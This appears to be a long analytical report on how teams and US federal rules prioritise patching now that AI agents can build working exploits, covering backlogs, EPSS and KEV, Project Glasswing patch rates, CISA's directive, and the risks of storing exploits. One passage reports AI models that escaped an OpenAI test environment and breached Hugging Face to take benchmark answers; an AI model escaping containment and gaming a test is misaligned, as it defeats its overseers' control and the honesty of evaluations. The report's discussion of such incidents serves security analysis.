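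| Share marked urgent | Time to clear, 150 new flaws a month | Time to clear, 225 new flaws a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 months | 0.4 months |
| 20% | 1.7 months | 1.9 months |
| 50% | 6.7 months | 13 months |
| 72% | 17 months | never |
| 100% | never | never |

If the test marks a fifth of the flaws as urgent, the team catches up on the urgent ones in under two months. After that, only 30 urgent flaws arrive each month, which leaves 120 fixes for everything else.

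If working exploits mark 72% of flaws as urgent, which was Quantro's success rate, the team spends 17 months fixing only those flaws. The backlog then still holds 1,000 flaws, all without working exploits, though many may be exploitable. If new flaws arrive 50% faster, 162 urgent ones come in each month and the team can fix only 150. The faster rate in the last column is plausible because the number of published CVEs rose 45% in half a year, although any one organisation runs only some of the affected software.

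A proof gives only a yes or no, so a team with 720 proved flaws would still need EPSS or some local knowledge to put them in order. EPSS gives every flaw a score, so a team that can make 40 fixes takes the top 40.

Counting flaws also exaggerates how many decisions a team has to make. One update can fix many flaws, and Cyentia found in its second volume that allowing for this could improve a ranking's efficiency by up to 50%. Updates are also getting larger. Oracle's July 2026 update fixed 1,449 flaws, compared with 309 a year earlier, and Microsoft's fixed a record 622, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). An administrator decides when to install the whole update and seldom picks out single flaws. One working exploit might be a good reason to install it early, but 50 more would add little reason to hurry.

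### What holds up a fix

Much of the delay in patching comes after a team decides what to fix. Someone must test the update, find a time when the system can go down, and get approval. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) calls a two-week approval cycle a security risk in itself. Industrial sites have better reason for caution, because a bad update can stop a plant. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, advises operators of old industrial equipment to divide up their networks and control testing tightly.

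Some flaws never reach the queue because they are on servers that nobody knows about, and ranking can't help with those. *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*, by the security vendor Simulint, lists devices that scanners miss and systems with no clear owner among the common causes of slow patching.

Neglected machines may also explain why attackers still use old flaws so often. Verizon found attack activity in the past year for 991 of the 1,526 flaws in the KEV catalog. Nearly half of the 991 were attacked almost every day, and 80% of these had CVE numbers from before 2024, so organisations had about two years' notice to fix them.

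Other flaws have no patch, because the vendor has ended support or a volunteer has abandoned the project. A working exploit can show that such a flaw is dangerous, but the organisation still has to isolate or replace the system. For small abandoned libraries, Anthropic suggests having a language model rewrite the few functions the organisation uses.

Proofs could speed up some of these steps. A manager who must approve an outage may find a successful attack on a copy of the system more persuasive than a score of 9.1. The team can also rerun the exploit after the update to check that the hole is closed. Even if the team doesn't use proofs to order the queue, they could shorten the work on each flaw and so let the team fix more of them.

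### What happened when AI-found flaws reached their makers

A software maker has to write a patch before anyone can install it. Project Glasswing has shown how quickly makers can write patches when reports accumulate. Anthropic started the project in April 2026 to find flaws with Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had similar models. About 50 partners search their own software, while Anthropic searches open-source projects and reports the flaws to their maintainers.

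*The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (Garrity, 2026) compared 1,611 of these findings with Anthropic's 90-day disclosure deadline and found that only 27 had patches by 21 July. This figure was out of date because it came from a public ledger that Anthropic had not updated since May. VulnCheck had noticed by June that the count was stuck at 27. Anthropic's dashboard already showed 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws on 22 May, according to a post on a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

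The share of reported flaws that had been patched later rose but was still low. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and 629 of the flaws (12%) had patches. Since May, reported flaws had increased by about 3,500 and patches by about 530, so the number of unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

The 12% probably understates how well maintainers are doing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms that need no patch. Some of the others are recent. Anthropic also warned in May that it was probably missing unannounced fixes. But "patched" here means only that the maintainers have released a fix, which users may not have installed.

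The records are also inconsistent. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked again after Anthropic updated the ledger in late August and found 421 findings listed as patched on the dashboard, but only 202 marked as fixed and 245 as withdrawn in the ledger. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, had already called the low number of patches weird in June and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic has since published more, and its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered some totals in November after finding that many reports were duplicates.

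In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic blamed the small number of patches partly on the early date and partly on a shortage of people to check and fix flaws. Some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic said a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average. But only 75 of 530 serious bugs had patches by then, and the average presumably leaves out the other 455, so it is a poor guide to how long a maintainer with a backlog will take.

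Companies that fix their own code have moved much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that it had found while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that its code-scanning tool helped customers patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributes the difference largely to the fact that these customers own the code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The customers could also choose which findings to work on, so the comparison is not a fair test of speed. It does suggest that the shortage is worst in volunteer projects, on which many commercial products depend.

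### Whether a working proof speeds the fix

Anthropic tells people who report flaws to include a proof that the maintainer can run, because it is more credible than an explanation. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg, writes that reports made with AI often include good code for reproducing the problem, which used to be hard for reporters to produce. He says AI is still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at judging severity, but that people are too.

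In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) describes spending almost all his days on reported flaws. He verifies the claim, assesses how much it matters, writes a patch, works out when the bug first appeared, writes an advisory and deals with the reporter. A runnable proof shortens only the first of these tasks, though it may also help him test the patch. The reports are much better than they used to be, but they arrive so fast that the backlog grows whenever he slows down.

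A bad proof can waste time. LWN, a Linux news site, describes a report sent to curl in May 2025 that included a proof of concept, a description of the test setup and output from a debugging tool, but the flaw was not real. Findings from the strongest models also need checking. Anthropic's outside reviewers confirmed 94% of the Glasswing findings they examined, yet Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that Mythos found only one vulnerability in curl. Garrity adds that Mythos had reported five, of which three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

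Claude and the maintainers also disagreed on severity in Garrity's comparison, where Claude rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer who relied on Claude's ratings would treat nearly every finding as urgent, like the team in the bottom rows of the table above. *Security Stagflation*, by the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), blames backlogs for the closure of programmes at curl and at HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws.

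This evidence is testimony from a few people, not a comparison of how long fixes take with and without a proof. It suggests that a good proof saves some checking but leaves most of the work of fixing the vulnerability.

### Known attacks first, then EPSS

Security specialists disagree about what a team should do with a queue it cannot finish. In April, Anthropic advised patching everything in the KEV catalog immediately, then everything above a chosen EPSS score. Empirical Security, which maintains EPSS, agrees. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly gives much the same advice and adds that the cut-off should depend on the team's capacity or tolerance for risk. It also recommends replacing deadlines based on severity, such as 15 days for critical flaws and 30 for high ones, with deadlines based on the chance of attack and the system's exposure.

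This view has the best evidence because researchers have tested its rankings against later attacks. VentureBeat also describes a study that tested a filter of KEV, then EPSS, then CVSS on 28,377 vulnerabilities. Such tests measure how well a rule picks out attacked flaws, not whether an organisation that follows the rule suffers fewer break-ins.

In the 2021 data, about 12% of the CVEs found in organisations' systems had an EPSS score above 0.1, slightly less than the 15% of open flaws that the median team closed in a month. The comparison is rough, because EPSS has changed a great deal since then and the two percentages count different things, but it suggests that a team can set an EPSS cut-off it can keep up with. The team would still have to patch almost every machine, since 95% of the machines in the study had at least one flaw above 0.1.

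In Verizon's data, the chance that attackers return to a flaw falls by about half within 30 days of the last recorded attack, and after a year it is about the same as for a flaw with no recorded attacks. Verizon therefore suggests that a flaw outside the KEV catalog with recent attack activity may deserve a fix before a flaw in the catalog that attackers have stopped exploiting.

Anthropic also recommends patching internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. When exploits took skilled people days or weeks to write, the rule applied to only a few emergencies. If an agent can write one for most web flaws in minutes, the rule would apply to most patches for those applications, and few teams could follow it.

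The maintainers of EPSS admit that a global forecast is not enough on its own. Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* argues that most teams get stuck when they try to add facts about their own systems. Empirical sells models trained on a customer's data to solve this problem, so it has a commercial interest in the claim.

### Proofs from the organisation's own systems

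Companies that test customers' defences want to fill the gap with proofs. Abbasi argues that organisations should send flaws they have confirmed in their own environment straight to automatic fixing. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *Qualys CISO on what security teams can do as exploit campaigns grow*, Nathan Smolenski, the head of security at Qualys, proposes measuring a team's speed from when a confirmed exploit can reach one of the organisation's systems to when the team has checked that the fix works. The usual measure starts when somebody discloses the flaw.

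The argument is strong in principle, because fewer flaws should prove exploitable on a faithful copy of the organisation's own system than on a bare copy of the software. The urgent list could then be short enough for the team to finish.

There is much less evidence that this approach works in practice. Abbasi compares results between years but doesn't compare organisations that use confirmed exploits with those that don't, and he gives no before-and-after result for the approach. The organisations that did best in the Qualys data patched flaws before CISA listed them, which Abbasi credits to threat intelligence and advanced scoring systems. That is closer to an argument for forecasts than for proofs. The share of KEV findings fixed this early also fell, from 17% in 2024 to 12% in 2025.

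Czarniak, who works for Mandiant, proposes a compromise that uses a proof as one input to a score out of 100. In his sample formula, the flaw's severity counts for 20% of the score, the importance and exposure of the system for 40%, and the threat for 40%. The threat score is 100 if relevant attackers are using the flaw, 75 if a proof of concept exists or agents can easily exploit that kind of flaw, and 25 if an exploit is theoretical and complex.

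Suppose two flaws each have a CVSS score of 8.0. One has a proof but sits on an internal machine with no sensitive data, so its system score is 25. Its total is 16 + 10 + 30 = 56. The other has only a theoretical exploit but sits on a public server with customer data, so its system score is 100. Its total is 16 + 40 + 10 = 66, and the team fixes it first. Czarniak expects organisations to choose their own weights, and different weights could reverse the order. But if agents can exploit most flaws, most will score 75 for threat whatever the weights are, and having a proof will no longer help rank them.

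### Automatic patching

Another answer is to install more patches without ranking them first. Anthropic recommends automating updates and restarts wherever the organisation can accept the risk of an outage. It tells small organisations without security staff to turn on automatic updates everywhere, and calls this their most effective single step. Larger organisations would still have to rank whatever they can't automate. Abbasi goes further than most, arguing that no increase in staff or tools will close the gap while people have to approve each fix.

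The first-week figures in Verizon's data are the same every year, which fits this diagnosis, since approvals and maintenance windows take time however many people a team has. But the published curves don't separate machines that update automatically from those patched by hand, so they can't show whether automation would overcome the limit.

Empirical Security and O'Reilly object that fixing flaws faster without choosing the right ones breaks systems and wastes effort. Empirical's *The Knowing Machine* argues that the work of treating every critical flaw as urgent grows with the number of flaws, while the real threat does not. This is a good objection to paying agents to write and install custom fixes for everything, but a weaker one to installing ordinary vendor updates on office laptops, where each extra fix takes very little work. To manage the risk of breakage, Smolenski proposes sorting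 systems into tiers, keeping people reviewing the changes, and having a way to undo bad ones.

Automation would also make proofs more useful, because it shortens the list that people have to sort. Suppose automatic updates take care of 60% of the flaws in the earlier example, leaving 400 in the backlog and 60 new ones a month, and the remaining fixes are twice as hard, so the team manages only 75 a month. If proofs mark 72% of these flaws, the team clears the marked ones in about nine months, compared with 17 without automation. That is still slow, so a harder test or an EPSS cut-off would have to shorten the list further.

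The remaining flaws would mostly be on systems that are expensive to patch, where a proof is more useful than on a laptop that updates overnight. A bank that has to shut down its payment system for a weekend to install a fix has good reason to spend money first on finding out whether an attacker could get in. If the agent succeeds against a faithful copy of the system, the bank can justify the outage. If the agent fails, that is weaker evidence, and the bank should probably still install the fix at the next planned shutdown.

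## What official patching rules accept as evidence

US federal agencies have less freedom than a private bank to choose what to patch first, because CISA sets much of the order through binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must follow. CISA's latest directive, issued on 10 June 2026, bases each vulnerability's deadline on four facts, and a working exploit could be relevant to two of them.

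### Four questions, sixteen combinations

According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on these questions:

- Is the vulnerable system publicly exposed, so that strangers can reach it over the internet or another public network?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Could an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the system?

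Neither CVSS nor EPSS plays a part. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the outcome for each of the sixteen combinations.

| | Internal, not automatable | Internal, automatable | Exposed, not automatable | Exposed, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, partial control | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days |
| Not in KEV, total control | Next upgrade | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days |
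| In KEV, partial control | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, total control | 14 days | 3 days and a check | 3 days and a check | 3 days and a check |

"Next upgrade" means the system's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. The "check" is a forensic triage, a search for signs that an intruder has already broken in. *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that deadlines run in calendar days, so the deadline for a flaw disclosed on a Friday can include the weekend.

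*CISA tells govt agencies to patch critical exploited flaws in 3 days* (Toulas, 2026) reports that the directive "supersedes and revokes" two older ones. The first, from 2019, covered critical and high-severity flaws on internet-facing systems. The second, CISA's *BOD 22-01* from 2021, created the KEV catalog and normally gave agencies two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. CISA has kept exposure and past exploitation as tests, dropped severity scores, and added tests for automation and control.

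CISA set different patching deadlines for two flaws it listed in August 2026. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) reports a three-day deadline for CVE-2019-1068, which lets an attacker run code on a Microsoft SQL Server database. CVE-2015-3246, a flaw in a Linux library for managing user accounts, got two weeks because an attacker must already be on the machine to use it. Both would have had six months under the 2021 directive's default rule.

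The answers can also differ between machines. If the Linux flaw gave total control of a publicly exposed server, the table would require a fix in three days even though attackers could not automate the attack. If CISA had never listed the flaw, an agency could leave it unpatched on an internal machine until the next upgrade.

The directive binds only civilian agencies, though CISA encourages everyone to follow it. In CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, Garrity said that India and the United Kingdom had issued similar guidance.

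### Where a working exploit could change the answers

A working exploit built by an AI agent doesn't count as evidence for listing a vulnerability in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, because an agent's success on a test copy isn't an attack. To establish that a vulnerability has been exploited, CISA relies on reports from security vendors and researchers, its own incident response work and paid threat intelligence services. If a report of exploitation isn't reliable enough, CISA's analysts note the vulnerability internally and wait for more evidence.

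It is less clear whether a working exploit shows that a flaw is automatable. CERT/CC defines a flaw as automatable if attackers can reliably automate four steps: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. An agent that builds and runs an exploit without help has automated the second step and, on the test copy, the fourth, but this may be no evidence that the other two can be automated. If the attack works only when an employee opens a malicious file, for example, the attacker still has to persuade somebody to open it, however well the exploit works in the laboratory. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, which the agency could test by running the exploit repeatedly.

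A working exploit is better evidence of how much control an attacker can gain. CERT/CC counts control as total if the attacker can make the vulnerable software do anything, or can read all the information on the system. An exploit that runs any command the attacker chooses would normally meet that standard. One that reads only a few files would not, although a stronger agent might later gain more control through the same flaw.

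Changing both answers would shorten the deadline for an exposed flaw outside the KEV catalog from 60 days to 3, and for an internal one from the next upgrade to 60 days. The directive therefore gives exploit evidence more influence than CISA's older SSVC tree did, where public exploit code could never lead to the most urgent outcome.

That influence could overload agencies. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of vulnerabilities needed a fix within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Only flaws that are not automatable can wait that long. Suppose an agency has 1,000 open flaws, 600 of them waiting, and agents build exploits for 72% of the 600, the share Quantro's agents managed in its sample. If the agency treated every exploit as proof of automation, 432 flaws would get a 60-day deadline. A team working at Empirical's median rate would fix about 300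 flaws in that time, not counting new ones. An agency that required evidence for all four steps would move fewer flaws to the 60-day deadline, but it would have to do more work on each.

### Who supplies the answers

Agencies decide for themselves whether a system is exposed. CISA says it publishes the other three answers for every CVE through services such as Vulnrichment, which adds CISA analysts' judgements to CVE records. But Garrity found in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that only 45.8% of CVEs had the necessary SSVC data when the directive came out, which left agencies to judge automation and control for the rest.

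Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells its own answers and says they cover 90% of CVEs, so it gains from drawing attention to the missing ones. Some of the missing answers may also be for old CVEs that few agencies still have on their systems. But Carpenter also warned that the data had never covered all CVEs, and that few commercial scanners could use the data. NIST had promised to start adding the data to its own database on 17 June.

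A working exploit could help most where CISA has not published its own judgment of automation and control. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), notes that CISA gives agencies some guidance on judging both but warns that the information may be incomplete or hard to verify. Testing the exploit in a controlled setting would give an agency firmer evidence than the CVE description.

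CISA's deadlines are maximums, so an agency whose AI agent takes total control of a copy of its server can patch sooner than CISA's answer requires. Relying on a failed test to patch later than CISA's answer requires would be much riskier, and CISA stated under the 2021 directive that it grants no waivers from its directives.

People also disagree about what counts as exposure. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, asks in a post for runZero whether a server behind a firewall becomes "publicly exposed" when someone discovers a flaw that could make the firewall let all traffic through. He thinks the server should count as exposed if attackers are using the firewall flaw, but finds the case harder if there is no evidence that they are. An agent could test on a copy of the network whether the firewall flaw can be combined with a flaw on the server, but an agency would still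 have to decide whether a possible route in counts as exposure.

### Cloud services must assume automation

FedRAMP is the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal use. Under rules it announced six days after the directive, a provider must treat every exploit as automatable unless the provider has evidence to the contrary (FedRAMP, 2026).

If a provider applied CISA's table on that assumption, the deadline would shorten in six of the eight combinations of the other three answers. For example, the deadline for an exposed flaw that gives partial control and is not in the KEV catalog would drop from 60 days to 14. An agent-built exploit would not change the automation answer, because the provider must already assume what the exploit would show.

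The rule allows a provider's own evidence only to show that an attack is *not* automatable. A provider with a long queue would have a reason to offer an agent's failure to build an exploit as such evidence. It would usually be poor evidence, because so many runs fail before any attack begins. An explanation of what prevents automation, such as a step that a person must approve, would be much more convincing.

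FedRAMP also requires providers to judge whether a flaw is likely to be exploitable, and a successful exploit is direct evidence that it is. Providers may reduce the danger without fully fixing the flaw, for instance by changing the system so that attackers can no longer reach the flaw from the internet or automate the attack. Rerunning an exploit that worked before the change would be a good test of the change.

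The rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, when the directive's deadlines take effect for agencies. FedRAMP had planned to wait until June 2027, but decided that CISA would not accept slow adoption and that the monthly scans most providers relied on were not enough. Providers that are not ready can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it.

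### Which flaws NIST still analyses

Evidence of real attacks also affects which flaws NIST examines first. Since April 2026 it has prioritized three groups, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Changing CVE Enrichment for Vulnerability Database* (2026): flaws in the KEV catalog, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software designated as critical. A tested exploit does not put a flaw in any of these groups.

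NIST admits that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and anyone can email to ask for an analysis of a particular CVE. A working exploit would strengthen the request, but NIST promises only to schedule the work as resources allow. It also moved all its backlogged, unanalysed CVEs from before March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" category. A company that finds one of those flaws on its servers may have to rely on the vendor's description and its own tests.

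In 2025 NIST proposed a measure called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), which estimates the chance that attackers have *already* used a flaw. It does so from the flaw's past EPSS scores, one for each 30-day period. Leaving out an adjustment for an incomplete final period, the formula is:

LEV = 1 − (1 − first score) × (1 − second score) × … × (1 − latest score)

A flaw that scored 0.05 in each of twelve periods would have an LEV of 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. If the true chance in each period were 0.01, the LEV should have been about 11%, so small errors in each period's score can add up to a large one over time.

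LEV could help identify flaws that belong in the KEV catalog but are missing from it. But it cannot account for a private exploit, because EPSS scores are its only input. It also inherits EPSS's weakness with attacks that detectors miss, so a flaw used quietly against a few victims could have a low LEV even after years of exploitation.

### Whether three days is realistic

CISA says it set the short deadline because attackers may soon need much less time to turn a published patch into an attack. Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, argued that agencies can't take weeks to patch systems that attackers can exploit autonomously, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. He said CISA chose three days instead of 24 hours because it believed agencies could manage three. CISA discussed the new deadlines with a few agencies beforehand,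 and it expects agencies to find the time by postponing low-risk fixes.

Another reason to concentrate on exposed systems is how intruders behave once inside a network. Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* reports CISA's observation that they usually spread by using the tools installed there, not by exploiting more software flaws. Dividing up the network and tightening logins protect against that better than faster patching does.

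Beardsley supports the direction of the directive, but in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline today. Verizon's figures on how slowly organisations close KEV findings support his doubt, although those organisations did not face this deadline. CISA had already set three-day deadlines for 31 KEV entries when it issued the directive, and he expects that number to soar. The 1% figure doesn't rule this out, because it comes from one agency's flaws at one time.

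Wiley Rein's lawyers call the timelines "bordering on unrealistic". They object that the directive does not address flaws that have no patch or that attackers use before CISA lists them. They also worry that companies will mistake the schedule for a standard everybody must meet. Carpenter expects particular trouble in large organisations where a committee must approve each change.

The forensic check makes the work harder. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes a recommended timetable that starts when CISA adds a flaw to the catalog. Within two hours, an agency should work out whether it needs the check. Within the first day, it should collect any evidence that a restart would erase, and then install the patch. It should report any break-in by the end of the third day.

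An agency can sometimes gain time by taking a system off the internet. If a flaw is automatable, gives an attacker total control and isn't in the KEV catalog, this would extend the deadline from 3 days to 60. That may be the best option for an agency that can't test a fix in time, if the public can do without the service.

CISA has continued to set short deadlines for fixing flaws that are under attack. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that CISA had ordered agencies to address flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, although the extent of successful attacks was still unclear. CISA needs evidence that attackers have used a flaw, but it does not wait to learn how many victims there are.

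### A clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds

A separate federal scheme may make more use of exploit proofs. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on 2 June, required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that volunteer. The clearinghouse's tasks include coordinating the search for software flaws, validating them, and deciding which to fix first. The order also required CISA to issue new directives within 30 days, and the patching directive followed eight days later.

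The order does not define validation. Running an exploit would be the most direct method, but reproducing a crash or having an expert read the code might also count. A clearinghouse that required a working exploit would still have to rank the flaws that had one.

The White House launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle. It coordinates repairs but can't order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

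At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Data protection would matter more if the clearinghouse validated flaws by exploiting them, because it could then hold working attacks on software that nobody had yet patched.

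## The risks of storing working exploits

Like the clearinghouse, anyone who proves a flaw exploitable by building an exploit would hold a tested, working attack. The team that proved 720 of its 1,000 flaws exploitable would have 720 such exploits, filed by CVE number.

The damage a thief could do with stolen exploits depends partly on who held them. A company's security team has a small collection, but probably keeps it close to the patch queue, which lists the machines that still have each flaw. A vendor's collection covers many customers. An AI laboratory may have exploits for flaws it has reported but nobody has fixed. Governments keep some exploits for spying, and research archives share theirs so that other people can repeat experiments.

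### Thefts and leaks

The US National Security Agency (NSA) built an exploit called EternalBlue for a flaw in Windows file sharing. On 14 April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it along with other NSA tools. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, reportedly because the NSA had warned it about the theft. On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread between machines without any action by their users. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue, followed in June and caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to a White House assessment.

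The NSA had reportedly used the exploit for over five years without telling Microsoft, so for most of that time it was unlike a working exploit for a published flaw. By the day of the leak it was similar, because a patch existed and many machines didn't have it. WannaCry's victims had two months to install the patch, except those on old versions such as Windows XP, for which Microsoft offered no free patch until after the attack. The comparison exaggerates the danger of an ordinary store of exploits, since very few flaws let an attack spread by itself across the world.

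The theft from FireEye, a US security company, did much less visible harm. In December 2020 FireEye announced that state-backed hackers had stolen its red-team tools, which its staff used to imitate attackers when testing customers' defences. None of the tools exploited a flaw unknown to the affected software's vendor. FireEye immediately published more than 300 countermeasures, mostly rules for detecting the tools, and a list of 16 CVEs to patch first. It said it had seen no sign that anyone had used the stolen tools, although careful hackers might have used them without being detected.

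FireEye's stolen collection resembled a store of working exploits for published flaws, and the owner of such a store could respond to a theft as FireEye did, by listing the flaws to patch first. But FireEye's list covered only 16 CVEs. If thieves took Quantro's exploits for 2,183 flaws, the list would be longer than most teams could finish.

In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can write exploits. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that a handful of people in a private chat group began using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was hosted. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of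 impact on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

Nobody reported stolen exploits in that case, but someone who can use such a model may be able to build new ones. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the companies with access could probably use the model, which made a leak nearly inevitable. A vendor that let all its customers' staff download its exploits would face the same problem.

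The closest precedent for a break-in at a store of working exploits is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and datasets. The intruders were AI models that had escaped from an OpenAI test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). They were being tested on the ExploitGym benchmark and went looking for the answers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer assets the models accessed were five datasets' solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related benchmark.

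Both benchmarks use known flaws, and *CyberGym* (2025) includes only those that developers had patched at least three months earlier. A criminal group with the same solutions would still have had a head start against organisations that were months behind on their patches. Some of the solutions would have been of little use to the group, because a CyberGym solution only has to trigger a flaw and may just crash the program. The intruders also obtained several credentials, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

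### What a stolen copy is worth

An attacker with a capable agent can often rebuild an exploit from the patch, so stealing a copy may save little. If Quantro's median cost of $2.83 per exploit is typical, rebuilding all 2,183 of its exploits would cost about $6,200 in computing. By this argument, storing exploits for published vulnerabilities adds little to what attackers can already get.

At least one group of attackers has started using AI to build exploits from patches. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an attack system that its researchers named exploit_agent. According to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026), the system compares widely used software before and after each patch, infers what the vendor fixed, drafts an exploit and runs it. Google believes the group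 used it in the first cyberattack in which AI handled every stage. Data on the operators' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the researchers found all this because the operators had left the server exposed. Attackers therefore have trouble protecting their stores too. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into. North Korean state hackers have also been building a collection. The Next Web reports that the group APT45 sent an AI model thousands of prompts to analyse CVEs and check exploits.

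These findings support the argument for ordinary flaws in popular software. John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, said most attackers are "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. But the exploits attackers build themselves often don't work. After developers patched two PHP flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Otto reports that most didn't work. Someone who steals a store of proofs gets exploits that have already been checked, so the verification that helps a patching team also helps the thief.

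A stolen exploit also saves an attacker time, which matters most just after a patch comes out. Even KEV findings mostly stay open for more than a week, so a vendor that builds working exploits on the day flaws are published would hold them while most vulnerable machines were still unpatched.

For hard targets, a thief may get exploits that it could not build itself. On ExploitGym, the strongest models did far better than GLM-5.1, which anyone could download, and providers' filters can stop a group from paying to use stronger models for this work. GLM 5.3's later attacks on Firefox suggest that this advantage may last only months, but EternalBlue showed that a month can be long enough for a stolen exploit to do serious damage.

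The argument that attackers could rebuild a stored exploit from the patch fails for flaws that have no patch. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, twice the monthly number earlier in the year, so attackers want such flaws. Any working exploits for Anthropic's thousands of unpatched findings would be worth far more to a thief than exploits for last year's CVEs. Flaws in abandoned software are similar because they stay open for as long as anyone runs it.

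Proofs built against a copy of an organisation's own systems also reveal its local settings, accounts and network rules, which an attacker can't work out from a public patch. A stolen proof would show a route into a particular hospital or bank, so these proofs need the most protection, even when every flaw they use is well known.

### What researchers publish and withhold

Shaikh released FORGE's code, its result for each CVE and the verdicts from its audit under an open licence. In *FORGE*, Shaikh accepts that the system produces working exploits, but argues that three things limit the danger:

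- The test applications lack real defences, so an attacker would have to adapt the exploits.
- The system's stored knowledge describes types of weakness and does not contain attacks on particular targets.
- Rules for detecting the attacks accompany the exploits.

The need to adapt the exploits gives some protection, though another agent might adapt them. The detection rules are weaker protection than they seem. FORGE wrote rules for 380 of the 409 flaws it exploited. Shaikh found that 93.4% of the network rules raised no false alarms on harmless traffic, but did not test whether they would catch a real attack. Withholding the existing exploits would achieve little anyway, because anyone with the code and a suitable model can produce new ones for $1.50 per CVE.

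Ullah and colleagues built CVE-GENIE to create collections of verified exploits. They argue that such collections are scarce and that researchers need them to test bug-finding tools, patches and AI models. Shaikh could compare FORGE with CVE-GENIE only because Ullah and colleagues had published their results.

Other teams release their tests but withhold the exploits. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that search applications for flaws, releases 13 application environments and 495 automatic checks. It withholds the agents' exploits and run logs, which would give an attacker working exploits against the versions tested. Its makers also found 23 new flaws while building it and describe only those that are already public. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), which tests decoy systems that trap AI attackers, withholds its reference exploits and the attackers' full transcripts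 for the same reason.

Withholding exploits makes results harder to check, and serious errors can go unnoticed. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports anonymised outcomes but omits the exploit instructions and the raw records of the agents' runs, and it acknowledges that this limits independent repetition. In Gezgin and colleagues' test, 44% of the exploits that passed had never touched the flaw, which a list of verdicts would not have revealed. Quantro had Loginsoft check some of its results, which is a reasonable compromise, although a reviewer with no business ties to Quantro would be more convincing.

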